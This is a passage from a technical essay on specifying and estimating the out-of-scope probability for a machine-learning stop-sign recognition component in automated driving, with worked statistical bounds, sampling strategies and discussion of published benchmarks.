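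The algorithm sets the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. The bells are wide enough to close the gaps in crowded regions but narrow around isolated anchors, so a single odd recording adds little to the domain. To set the threshold ζ, the engineers hold back some recordings and decide what share of valid situations they will accept excluding by mistake. If they hold back 999 recordings and accept a share of 10%, ζ is the 100th-lowest affinity among those recordings. A future situation from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded.

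Engineers may also know that certain recorded situations are outside the domain. They set a maximum affinity ξ for these points, lower than ζ. If a point's affinity exceeds ξ, the algorithm narrows the bell that contributes most to it, and repeats this until none exceeds ξ. This guarantees the limit only at the recorded points, so a dangerous region with no recordings may still end up inside the domain.

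Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors. They knew the true domains from earlier research, so they could compare each derived domain with the true one on a million situations. With a permitted exclusion of 10%, more than 99% of the situations the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid situations for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% limit applies to situations like the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domains.

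The kernel method handled holes in the domain well. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues excluded from the domain aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. They compared the method with a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the excluded region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% of them when it had no outside points, and 0.55% when it used 62,192 recordings from that region as known outside points.

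The threshold must be chosen carefully when there are many attributes. In an artificial domain with five dimensions and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of outside points. With thresholds set from held-out data, the method rejected at least 93.6% of outside points in tests that included this domain.

For a stop-sign component, the method would suit attributes such as rain, light and speed, but it cannot easily handle "officially ordered", which has no natural scale of distance. Before placing the bells, the algorithm merges recordings of nearly identical situations, so that a busy road does not enlarge the domain just because it was recorded often. It stores the number of visits, but this number does not affect the boundary. The derived domain therefore contains no frequencies, and testers still need a sampling strategy.

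A more basic objection is that recordings show where a system has been, which may differ from where its makers intend it to be used. If the recording cars drove only from April to October, the derived domain would leave out snow, even if the system is meant for use all year. The domain would also include part of France if some drivers had gone to Strasbourg, whether or not the makers intended the system to be used there.

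Christensen and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the derived domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings and leaves out valid conditions that do not. They have not tested what happens when operating conditions differ from those in the recordings. They present the method as support for experts and one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. Werner similarly expects that existing data sets alone will probably not be enough to define a domain.

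That answer is adequate if the developers write the scope first and then compare it with the derived domain. They would see that the derived domain lacks the snowy streets in the scope, so they would know to collect images in winter. They would also find Strasbourg in the derived domain and notice that the scope omits it, which would alert them to a use they had not tested. If they defined the scope from the recordings instead, they would lose this comparison, because the test and the scope would come from the same summer and match perfectly.

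### A specification for "public streets in Germany"

The table applies these methods to the stop-sign component. The unit is still one encounter, and the particular limits are illustrative.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How testers sample it | Can the car check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Car in Germany, at least 50 m from the border | Random choice of journeys by the fleet | Yes, by GPS and map |
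| Access | Roads open to general traffic, whoever owns them | Separate groups for town streets and country roads, weighted by the fleet's encounters | Partly, if the map includes access |
| Sign | Officially ordered stop sign of a listed design | Match journeys with the road authorities' records | No |
| Concealment | Any, including a completely hidden sign | Keep every encounter from the records, even if no sign is visible | No |
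| Rain, snow and fog | Any | Extra encounters in bad weather, weighted back by weather records | No limit to check, but sensors can track the shares |
| Light | Any, including night and low sun | Groups by time of day and height of the sun | No limit to check, but clock and position give the sun's height |
| Vehicle and camera | Passenger car; named camera, mounting and software; lens up to eight years old | Record with this camera in cars of different ages | Mostly, though a slightly shifted mounting is hard to notice |
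| Date | Use until December 2027, if a yearly survey finds no new sign designs | Journeys from every season of 2022 to 2024 | Yes, by clock, provided it receives the survey result |

The scope lists separate dates for use and for recording because the test images were recorded before the period of use. The developers should state in the assurance case that they assume streets and signs will stay much the same until 2027, and describe the survey that would show whether this assumption had failed.

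To draw the sample, the testers choose journeys at random and mark each place where the route passes an officially ordered stop sign that faces the car. They group these encounters, sample at random within each group, and only then look at the images, so that hidden signs stay in the sample. Where the authorities' records are incomplete, the testers must send people to randomly chosen junctions to find signs missing from the records.

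Extra sampling is worthwhile mainly for rare conditions. If snow is present in 1% of encounters, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 1,000 snowy ones. A component that misses two signs in 1,000 would miss about two of these, too few to distinguish it from one that misses four or five in 1,000. With 10,000 snowy encounters, the first would miss about 20 and the second 40 to 50. But the limit of 149 misses that Kläs and colleagues calculated would no longer apply, because it is valid only if every encounter in the population has the same chance of selection. The testers would have to calculate the confidence bound from the weighted groups.

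Under this specification, a road worker's hand-held stop sign is out of scope if no official order authorizes it, even where the car has to obey it. The car cannot check for an order, so the component will keep running. The developers can estimate how often cars encounter such signs and count those encounters as out-of-scope use, or they can add hand-held signs to the scope and collect enough images of them for the test.

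## How the out-of-scope probability enters the safety calculation

A test on German images gives no failure rate for a road worker's hand-held sign, a French sign or a design introduced after the recordings. Cars will still encounter such signs while the component is running, and the target of 0.002 applies to those encounters too. Kläs and colleagues therefore combine the test result and the out-of-scope probability into one upper limit on the chance of an unflagged miss.

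### Deriving the bound

Pick one encounter at random from all those in which the component is running. Let p_unsafe be the probability that the component misses the sign without a warning, and p_OOS the probability that the encounter is outside the target application scope. Every encounter is either inside or outside, so

p_unsafe = P(miss and inside) + P(miss and outside).

Each term is the share of encounters of that kind multiplied by the miss rate among them. With the bar "|" standing for "given that", this becomes

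p_unsafe = P(miss | inside) · (1 − p_OOS) + P(miss | outside) · p_OOS.

Up to this point the calculation is exact. If developers can rule out any use beyond the scope, for example by strict rules on a closed site, p_OOS is zero and only the miss rate inside the scope remains. Otherwise they need a value for each of the two miss rates. For the rate inside the scope, they can use the upper confidence bound from the test, p_test. They have no such bound for the rate outside, so Kläs and colleagues set it to 1, the highest value a probability can have. The result is

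p_unsafe ≤ p_test · (1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS.

Multiplying out shows that the right-hand side equals

1 − (1 − p_test)(1 − p_OOS).

The product in this second form is the probability that an encounter is inside the scope and the component handles it correctly, if its miss rate there is p_test. Every other encounter counts as a failure. The bound rises with both p_test and p_OOS, so it stays valid if developers overestimate either.

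For example, let p_test be 0.0015 and p_OOS be 0.0005. Of a million encounters, 500 are outside the scope, and all of them count as misses. Of the 999,500 inside, the component misses at most about 1,499. The total is at most about 1,999 misses in a million, just within the target.

The confidence level applies to the whole sum. If p_test and the estimate of p_OOS each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too low, the combined bound has up to a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing. Kläs and colleagues ask only that the estimate of p_OOS be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level, and the worked example treats it as a known number.

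### How much failure the test may still show

Solving the bound for p_test gives the requirement on the test:

p_test ≤ (p_target − p_OOS) / (1 − p_OOS).

With a target of 0.002 and p_OOS at 0.0005, the limit is 0.0015 / 0.9995, or about 0.0015008. At a confidence level of 0.9999, an exact binomial calculation then gives a maximum of 106 misses in 100,000 images. With p_OOS at zero, the maximum is 149, one more than is allowed by the "less than 149" that Kläs and colleagues give. Out-of-scope use takes up a quarter of the target, but the maximum number of misses falls by 29%, because the margin for chance is proportionally larger when the counts are smaller.

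| Out-of-scope probability | Highest permitted p_test | Permitted misses in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 149 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 140 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 106 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.0020 | 0 | No result passes |

A component that passed the original test with 140 misses can therefore tolerate only about one out-of-scope encounter in 10,000. Kläs and colleagues treat p_OOS as a function that rises over time as signs and streets change, so the component may also pass at first and fail later. The value 0.0005 is p_OOS at one chosen moment.

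Once p_OOS reaches 0.002, out-of-scope use alone uses up the entire target. The component would then need a miss probability of exactly zero inside the scope, which no finite test can establish. Even a test of 100,000 images with no misses leaves an upper bound of about 0.00009 on the miss probability, so the practical limit for p_OOS is slightly above 0.0019.

Testing on more images only shrinks the margin for chance. At a p_OOS of 0.0005, a test on a million images would permit 1,358 misses, or 0.00136 per image instead of 0.00106. No number of German images would raise the permitted rate above 0.0015.

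Label errors also count against the same target. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, Kläs and colleagues lower the limit from 0.0015 to 0.0005, which permits 25 misses. A team in this position would probably gain more from checking its labels than from improving its model.

### Counting encounters

The test measures misses per encounter with a stop sign, so p_OOS must also be a share of encounters. Fleet records more often contain hours or kilometres, which can give a very different number. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres, 500 of them in French villages. The out-of-scope share of distance is 0.0005. But if the cars pass a stop sign every 50 km in Germany and every 10 km in those villages, they encounter 19,990 German signs and 50 French ones. The out-of-scope share of encounters is then 0.0025, which is above the target even if the component misses no German signs.

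The error can also go the other way. A family that crosses France by motorway to reach Spain may spend ten hours there without meeting a stop sign. Those hours add nothing to p_OOS, because the component has no stop signs to detect. Counting camera frames would also distort the estimate, since a car that approaches a junction in a slow queue records many more frames of the sign than one that arrives on an empty road.

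IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions, limits the failure rate over time for continuous functions, such as collision avoidance, and the probability of failure for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. Stop-sign recognition is closer to the second kind, with each sign as a demand. If the target for the whole vehicle is per hour, engineers need to know how many stop signs a car encounters per hour. At two signs per hour, a miss probability of 0.002 per sign means 0.004 misses per hour.

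### What a fleet average hides

Even with the right unit, one figure for a whole fleet can hide large differences between cars. Take 6,000 cars with equal numbers of encounters. A hundred belong to commuters who meet 3% of their stop signs in France, and the others never leave the scope. The fleet's p_OOS is 0.0005, and with a p_test of 0.0015 the fleet meets its target. For each commuter's car, though, the bound is

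0.0015 × 0.97 + 0.03 ≈ 0.031,

more than 15 times the target.

Whether this is acceptable depends on where the safety target came from. Kläs and colleagues mention two possible origins. A positive risk balance requires automated driving to be safer than human driving overall, so a fleet average may be the right measure. Minimum endogenous mortality limits how much a new technology may add to a person's risk of death. Drivers in Hanover who stay in Germany lower the fleet average, but not the risk to a commuter who crosses the border from Kehl. If the target rests on individual risk, developers should calculate p_OOS for groups of vehicles, for example by distance from the border, and require the bound to hold in the worst group.

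Averages over time cause the same problem. If a garage fits the wrong replacement camera, every later encounter of that car is out of scope, although the car's average out-of-scope probability over ten years may still be low.

### Assuming certain failure outside the scope

Kläs and colleagues make the deliberately unrealistic assumption that a component for German stop signs would miss every French one, because developers cannot representatively test the infinitely many inputs outside the scope. A representative sample requires a population with known frequencies, and the frequencies of these inputs are unknown. They include French signs, which the component may recognise nearly always, and images from an unsuitable camera, on which it may be almost useless. The average miss rate outside the scope depends on the mix of such cases, which can change from one year to the next.

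Many of these cases may resemble the tested ones, as France's red octagons do. *TrafficSignBench* found that countries that signed the Vienna Convention had, on average, signs equivalent in meaning to 92% of 34 Russian signs. That is evidence of shared rules, but not much evidence of what a camera would record.

To see what the assumption costs, let q be the true miss rate outside the scope. The requirement becomes

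p_test ≤ (p_target − q · p_OOS) / (1 − p_OOS).

If q is 0.1 and p_OOS is 0.0005, the component is allowed to miss 144 signs in the test instead of 106. Setting q to 1 could therefore lead a maker to reject a component that meets the target. Kläs and colleagues warn that safety arguments that leave out relevant evidence can keep useful systems off the road.

Despite this drawback, a pessimistic q is useful in practice because it makes up for some of the error in estimates of p_OOS, which are often rough. If the component really misses one out-of-scope sign in ten, the developers could underestimate p_OOS by a factor of ten and still have allowed for enough misses. Lowering q to 0.1 would remove that margin.

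Developers can also divide the out-of-scope cases into groups and test the component on the group they know best. Kläs and colleagues assume in their example that half of the out-of-scope cases occur abroad. Suppose all of these are in France, so French signs account for 0.00025 of encounters and other out-of-scope cases for another 0.00025. The developers draw 200 encounters at random from the fleet's French journeys, and the component misses none. The upper bound on its French miss rate, at a confidence level of 0.9999, is about 0.045. France then contributes roughly 0.00001 to the overall bound instead of 0.00025, and the number of misses permitted in the German test rises from 106 to 126.

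Two hundred images are enough because French encounters are so rare that even a loose bound on their error rate makes little difference. In effect, the developers have added France to the scope as a separately tested group, so they must split the permitted chance of error between two tests. This seems better than arguing from resemblance, since it takes only a few days of recording and replaces an opinion about how similar the octagonal signs are with a measurement.

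### Measured losses in unfamiliar places

Recent experiments give some idea of how far the true miss rate might be from 1. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, who left whole regions out of the training data, is the closest to the stop-sign case. They tested 19 models on nine regional collections of signs, and the lowest accuracy for any model in any region was 83.4%, on Slovenian signs. For Belgium, which borders both Germany and France, accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 96.2%. The models worked on cropped pictures, so they did not have to find the sign in a street scene.

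These error rates are far below 100% but far above 0.002. Much of the error isn't caused by crossing a border. ResNet50, the standard image-recognition network, got 7.4% of signs wrong when its training data covered all regions, and 11.0% on average when Zhao and colleagues excluded the test collection from training. The increase of about half is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of images. Developers also can't assume that a miss rate of 0.0015 at home would rise by the same proportion, to about 0.0022, abroad. A shift that adds three or four percentage points to a high error rate could add as many to a very low one.

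In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did test whether a system could find signs in full scenes. They trained a detector on camera images and laser range measurements from 14 European countries. They measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed signs, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The detector scored 0.55 on test data from the same collection and 0.38 on a collection from more than 60 countries, recorded with the same sensor configuration. Even for signs that appeared large in the image, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

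After further training on the larger collection, the detector scored 0.65 there, so the new images were not simply harder. But the two collections differ in their mix of signs and in how densely people labelled them, so the result shows a substantial loss without isolating the effect of any one border. Average precision also cannot be converted into a miss rate.

Complete driving models can lose much more performance in relative terms. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only in Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The collision rate of its planned paths was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, or 10 to 51 times as high. Adjusting the model during use lowered the Singapore rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%.

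Unlike a sign recogniser, a planner has to handle local road layout and traffic rules. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, found that scene understanding transferred between regions better than planning did. The Singapore figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a stop-sign component, but they do show that a very low failure rate in the home region does not guarantee a low one elsewhere.

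The change of country may not explain all of the apparent loss abroad. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined a standard driving benchmark in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained several models twice, once on the usual training data and once on data from separate areas of the same four cities. They compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

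For two of the three models with sensors, the share of scenes with a score of zero roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% and from 2.7% to 5.5%. For the third it rose from 12.1% to 15.1%. Nearly all the loss occurred at places the usual training drives had passed. At other places, the version trained on the usual data was hardly better than the other, which suggests that it had memorised streets. In another experiment, Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, and two models lost about 11 points out of 100 there but less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no loss from leaving out Pittsburgh, but they used a different model and partly re-rendered scenes.

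If the Boston model was trained on its test streets, its collision rate of 0.01% may partly reflect memorization, and the contrast with Singapore would overstate the effect of changing country. The same problem can affect p_test. If testers of the stop-sign component take most of their German images from junctions the training cars visited, they will underestimate its miss rate across Germany.

None of these experiments measures how often a German stop-sign component misses French stop signs. They suggest that assuming the component always fails is very pessimistic for a neighbouring country, but they don't provide a lower failure probability that developers could defend at a confidence level of 0.9999.

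### Borrowing experience from similar cities

Insurers have a similar problem when a driverless taxi service opens in a new city. They have to set a price before there are any local crashes, and assuming the worst would make the insurance unaffordable. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes weighting experience from other cities by how similar they are to the new one.

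The starting point is credibility theory, which insurers use to combine a small amount of local experience with a wider average:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate.

The weight Z rises with the amount of local experience. In the data Jang uses, the taxi company Waymo had 134 crashes in 46.6 million miles in Phoenix, or 2.90 per million miles, compared with an average of 5.59 across four cities. Z is 0.455 for Phoenix, so the city's estimate is 4.37 crashes per million miles.

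A new city has no local rate, so Jang estimates its deviation from the average from the deviations of known cities. A neural network converts data on roads, junctions, pedestrians and past crashes into coordinates, which it arranges so that areas with similar crash rates among human drivers lie close together. The distance between two cities then gives a similarity s between 0 and 1. With only one known city, whose deviation is α on a logarithmic scale, the new city's deviation has

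mean = s · α and variance = σ² · (1 − s²),

where σ² is the variance between cities in general. Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87, so knowing San Francisco exactly would remove about three quarters of the uncertainty about Boston's deviation. A city with a similarity of 0 would get the general average with the full uncertainty.

For Boston, the method predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. This is suspiciously low, since the four known cities have rates between 2.90 and 10.15. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, and the version involved in almost all the recorded crashes raises the rate about sixfold. Including it would bring the prediction for Boston to around seven.

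Jang also tested the method by leaving out one known city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. All the models that allowed cities to differ did far better than a single common rate. But the version with learned similarities, with a total log-likelihood of −30.2, did no better than one that treated all cities as interchangeable, which scored −28.2 (higher is better). Four cities are too few to show which version predicts better. In simulations that assumed the learned similarities were right, it took about twelve cities to detect their advantage over a simpler measure of similarity 80% of the time.

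Instead of assuming certain failure, the approach assumes that streets that are alike for human drivers are also alike for the automated system, and that the known cities differ from one another about as much as cities do in general. The makers of the stop-sign component have tested it in only one country, so they have no data on how much miss rates vary between countries. Any estimate for France would depend on a variance that someone chose beforehand.

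An insurer can also tolerate errors that a safety engineer can't. If the price is too low in Boston and too high in Denver, the insurer may still break even. A safety engineer needs a reliable upper limit, and the upper end of the Boston interval is already seven times the central estimate at a confidence level much lower than 0.9999. Similarity is too weak at present to justify a value for q, though with test results from a dozen countries it might help developers decide where to test next.

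### Narrow and wide scopes

Developers who cannot meet the target may be tempted to narrow the scope. Suppose 60% of a fleet's encounters happen in dry daylight, where the component misses 8 signs in 10,000, and 40% happen at night or in rain, where it misses 30 in 10,000. To keep the sums simple, take these as known rates. With all conditions in scope, the miss rate is

0.6 × 0.0008 + 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.00168.

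If another 0.0005 of encounters are out of scope for other reasons, the bound is about 0.0022, which is too high.

The developers now limit the scope to dry daylight, but the cars still use the component in all conditions. The miss rate inside the scope falls to 0.0008, but 40% of encounters are now outside it, so the bound rises to about 0.4. As with the snow-covered signs, excluding night and rain replaces their measured miss rate with an assumed rate of 1. The bound rises because the calculation no longer uses the developers' evidence for those conditions, even though the component and the streets have not changed.

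Narrowing the scope helps only if the developers also restrict use. If the car reliably switches the component off at night and in rain, the bound is 0.0008 + 0.0005, or about 0.0013. But the restriction has to work very well. If the component wrongly stays on in one of every 1,000 excluded encounters, a million encounters will include 400 out-of-scope uses alongside about 600,000 permitted ones, and the bound rises to 0.00197. If it stays on in one of every 500, the bound is about 0.0026, which is higher than with the wide scope.

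The figure of 0.0013 also covers only encounters in which the component is running. The car still meets 40% of its stop signs at night or in rain, and the driver or a map must handle those. Whether the vehicle as a whole becomes safer depends on how well those signs are handled.

Developers should also check that the conditions they exclude are the difficult ones, because a team that limits its scope to dry daylight on intuition might exclude the conditions in which its component works best. Lazar and colleagues tested a final system that combines camera and laser data, and it missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night. It missed 0.52% in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. They suggest that reflective signs stand out in headlights and that people drive more slowly at night and in bad weather, which gives the system more time to detect each sign. They also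 caution that the true miss rate at night may be higher, because human checkers find distant signs harder to verify in the dark. A camera-only component could behave quite differently.

A wide scope avoids the penalty for excluded conditions, but samples of rare weather take a long time to collect. Of the 221,068 driving sequences that Lazar and colleagues evaluated, 2,046 contained heavy snow, 27 contained a thunderstorm and one contained hail.

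## Estimating the probability from records of use

Developers need a value for the out-of-scope probability, p_OOS, whatever scope they choose. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues arrive at 0.0005 by combining records of where the fleet's vehicles have been, which images they captured, and how often traffic signs have changed. The figure is illustrative, and they don't show the calculation. They warn that developers can rarely derive p_OOS from statistics alone and usually need expert estimates too. How much the records can contribute depends on why a use falls outside the scope, because a trip to France and a badly fitted camera show up in different records.

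### Adding up the causes

An encounter with a stop sign can fall outside the scope for five main reasons. The car may be in the wrong place, or the weather or some other condition may exceed a permitted limit. The streets may have changed since the test. A garage may have changed the camera or the vehicle. Finally, a driver may be using the system on a kind of road its makers did not intend. Developers can estimate a probability for each cause and add them:

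p_OOS ≤ p_place + p_conditions + p_change + p_vehicle + p_misuse.

The sum is an upper bound because it counts some encounters more than once. Suppose that, in a million encounters, 250 happen abroad, 100 involve the wrong camera, and 20 are in both groups. Then 330 are out of scope, but the sum is 350. The inequality holds however the causes are related, so it doesn't matter whether people who travel abroad are also more likely to buy cheap replacement cameras. With five terms, the sum is at most five times p_OOS, since p_OOS is at least as large as the largest term.

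The developers also have to divide the permitted chance of error among the five estimates, so a confidence level of 0.9999 for the total requires 0.99998 for each estimate.

### Where the cars go

The fleet's position data is the natural source for the first term. Developers can match GPS traces with a map of stop signs to count encounters inside and outside Germany, without converting from hours or kilometres.

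However, the positions usually come from an earlier model with different owners. Data from a fleet of company cars driven around Hanover on weekdays is a poor guide to where a family estate car will be driven. The traces also show where people drove, which may not be where they will have the component switched on.

Gaps in the data can cause larger errors. If a car sends its position over the mobile network and its data contract ends at the border, the missing journeys are mostly the foreign ones. Developers who drop incomplete records would then delete the out-of-scope events they want to count. Counting every missing encounter as out of scope is safe, but it can raise the estimate considerably. If one encounter in 200 is missing, this adds 0.005 to the estimate, more than twice the whole safety target of 0.002.

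A family holiday shows how little foreign travel the target allows. If a car spends 14 days a year abroad with the component running, and its encounters are spread evenly over the year, then

p_OOS = 14 / 365 ≈ 0.038.

This is 19 times the whole target, even without counting the component's errors on German signs. A p_OOS of 0.0005 corresponds to about four and a half hours abroad per year. As a fleet average, it would allow one car in 77 to take such a holiday if all the others stayed in Germany.

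Encounters with stop signs are not spread evenly. Suppose the car covers 10,500 km a year in Germany and encounters a stop sign every 50 km, or 210 signs in total. On a holiday abroad, it drives 1,300 km on motorways without stop signs and 200 km through villages with a sign every 10 km. The 20 foreign signs are then 8.7% of the year's total. If the car drives only 20 km through villages, it encounters two foreign signs, or 0.9% of the total, which is still more than four times the target. Unless something switches the component off at the border, no plausible correction for driving habits will make this car compliant.

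### How many encounters the records must contain

Records may contain no out-of-scope use at all simply because they are short. The binomial calculation used for the test also applies here, with out-of-scope encounters in place of misses. If none of n independent encounters is out of scope, the upper bound p at a confidence level of 0.9999 comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0001, so p ≈ 9.2 / n.

Developers therefore need about 18,400 encounters, all in scope, to show that p_OOS is no higher than 0.0005. If any are out of scope, developers need more encounters.

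| Out-of-scope encounters found | Upper bound from n encounters | Encounters needed to show 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 / n | 18,400 |
| 1 | 11.8 / n | 23,500 |
| 5 | 19.6 / n | 39,100 |
| 10 | 27.8 / n | 55,500 |

The same arithmetic limits safety tests in general. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) considers a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million simulated situations. A vehicle exactly at this limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million tests without a severe outcome, so a perfect result on that many tests doesn't show that the vehicle is safe enough. The paper adds that failing to prove a vehicle unsafe is not the same as proving it safe. Likewise, developers who set p_OOS to zero because nobody has reported a problem haven't shown that it is zero.

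When one set of records can reveal several causes, it is better to count all out-of-scope encounters together. Suppose the developers find none from any of the five causes. If they calculate a separate bound for each cause at a confidence level of 0.99998 and add the five bounds, the total is about 54/n, so they need about 108,000 encounters to show that the probability is at most 0.0005. With a single combined count, they need 18,400. Separate terms are useful when the causes appear in different records, such as GPS traces and garage invoices.

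All these figures are valid only if the encounters are independent, and encounters on the same journey are not. A car that has just met a stop sign in Strasbourg will probably meet its next one in France too. Suppose the 18,400 encounters come from 920 journeys with 20 signs each, and each journey takes place entirely inside or entirely outside Germany. The first sign on a journey then shows whether the whole journey is in Germany, and the other 19 add no information about that. The developers therefore have 920 independent observations, and the bound is 9.2/920, or 0.01, which is 20 times the value they wanted to show.

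If encounters on a journey are only partly related, survey statisticians use a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated encounters and 1 for identical ones. With m encounters per journey, the sample has to be larger by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

For 20 encounters and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, and the developers need about 193,000 encounters. This correction is approximate, especially for rare events, so counting journeys instead of encounters is safer. Even journeys can be too small a unit, because a two-week holiday may consist of 30 journeys by the same car, all abroad.

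If developers draw encounters at random from a full year of records for the whole fleet, each draw has the same chance of being out of scope, regardless of the previous draws. Taking every encounter of a few hundred cars from January to May would produce as many data points but miss the summer holidays. Even a perfect random sample describes only that fleet in that year.

### Rain, speed and other measured conditions

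The specification for "public streets in Germany" permits any weather, so no encounter with a stop sign is out of scope because of the weather. If a maker limits the scope to, for example, rain below 10 mm per hour, it has to estimate how often cars encounter stop signs in heavier rain.

Weather services have long records from many places, but their measurements may be too coarse. If it rains at 30 mm per hour for ten minutes and then stops, an hourly record shows 5 mm. The hour looks permissible even though a car at a junction may have been in rain at three times the limit. Developers also have to combine weather data with traffic data. If they multiply the share of rainy hours by the average number of cars, they assume that people drive as much in a storm as in sunshine. Rain sensors in the fleet measure conditions where and when the cars are driven, but a few years of their data will contain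 few severe storms.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, developed a method for estimating how often a measured condition exceeds a chosen range. Their purpose was different: they wanted to quantify "foreseeable" in a United Nations regulation that requires automated lane-keeping systems to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

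Their method has three steps. They choose a kind of situation that belongs to the system's operational design domain, such as a car ahead braking. They count how many times per hour it occurs. Then they estimate the distribution of its measurements, such as how hard the other car brakes. From these,

rate outside the range = occurrences per hour × P(measurement outside the range).

De Gelder and Op den Camp fix an acceptable rate and solve for the range. Developers who have written a scope know the range, so they can use the same equation to find the rate. To estimate p_OOS, they need only the equation's last factor, the share of occurrences outside the range, provided that each occurrence is an encounter with a stop sign.

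The difficult step is estimating the distribution at its extremes, where there are few data. One of their two approaches, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on each recorded value and adds the curves together. It assumes no particular shape for the overall distribution, but beyond the most extreme record the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the bells. They use the usual Gaussian bell and acknowledge that convenience is their only reason for choosing it.

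The other approach relies on extreme value theory. It uses only the values above a high threshold and models the excess z over that threshold as

P(excess > z) = (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ),

where the data determine γ and β. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises, which gives a theoretical reason for extending the curve beyond the largest recorded value. In its basic form the approach handles one measurement at a time.

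The recordings used to try out both approaches cover 20 drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, 63 hours in all. A car ahead braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. The table shows each approach's estimates of the average deceleration that braking cars exceed at two given rates.

| Rate of harder braking | Kernel density estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
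| 0.01 per hour | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

For a scope that permits braking of up to 5.41 m/s², the two methods differ by a factor of about 50. The kernel estimate is that a car would leave the scope 0.01 times per hour, while the fitted extreme value curve gives about 0.0002 times per hour. Part of the gap may arise because the kernel range also has a limit on speed. Even so, two reasonable methods applied to the same 63 hours can give very different values for a rare exceedance.

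De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that 63 hours are too few for rates below 0.01 per hour, and suggest that the number of hours should be roughly 1 divided by the rate. If a car meets two stop signs per hour, a p_OOS of 0.0005 means one out-of-scope encounter per 1,000 hours on average, so by their rule, developers would need about 1,000 hours. To show by direct counting that p_OOS is no higher than 0.0005, at a confidence level of 0.9999, they would need at least 9,200 hours without an out-of-scope encounter.

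They also require the recordings to match the operational design domain. This requirement has to change for p_OOS, because the question is how often a car will leave its permitted conditions. Their own recordings come from one route, in daytime and good weather, so they could not be used to estimate how often a fleet meets heavy rain. The recordings need to cover the conditions cars will meet in use, including those the makers never designed for.

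### Change since the test

Most changes to streets after the recordings, such as new buildings at a junction, are permanent. The share of encounters that differ from anything in the sample therefore tends to grow, which is why Kläs and colleagues let their function p_OOS(t) only increase with time.

Such a function can be used to calculate how long the test result supports the safety argument. Suppose p_OOS is 0.0003 when recording ends and rises by 0.0001 a year. If the component missed 106 signs in the test, p_OOS can be at most 0.0005, so the safety argument holds for two years. If it missed 64, the limit is 0.0010 and the argument holds for seven years. These periods start when recording ends, not when the car is sold. If recording ended in December 2024, p_OOS has already been rising for two years when a car is sold in December 2026.

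The real probability also varies by season, since more people drive abroad in August than in November. A function that only increases can still be a valid upper bound if it stays above the summer peaks.

To estimate the effect of changes to signs, developers can start from Kläs's count of more than 40 changes in Germany in 2017. That total covers all kinds of sign, while the component recognises only one. Suppose the official catalogue contained 1,000 kinds and changes affected them evenly. The stop sign would then have a 4% chance of changing in a given year. If it did change and the authorities replaced one in 20 stop signs within that year, 5% of encounters would be out of scope by the end of the year. Multiplying the two percentages gives an average contribution of 0.002. Most likely the design would not change and the contribution would be zero, but a change would raise it to 0.05, which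 is 25 times the target.

An average rate of past updates is therefore a poor basis for estimating this term. Authorities must publish a new design before they put it up, so developers can learn of the change in time if someone is responsible for checking. The yearly survey in the specification costs little and is far more informative than the 2017 count.

New kinds of road users can also appear suddenly. *Of Sisyphus and Heracles*, a Lamarr Institute article about testing AI, gives the example of a network for recognising road users whose inputs include e-scooters for the first time after a change in the law. For a stop-sign component, scooters are part of the background, but a row of them parked at a corner could hide a sign or cause the model to make errors.

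Sales or registration figures show how many scooters there are, but developers need to know what share of stop-sign images contain one. They can get this share from the fleet's recorded images once scooters are on the streets. Suppose it is 2%. A German street with a scooter on it still satisfies the scope as written, but the test sample no longer represents that street. If the developers count all these encounters as out of scope, p_OOS rises by 0.02, which is ten times the target. Scooters are too common to exclude this way, so the developers have to collect new images and test the component on them.

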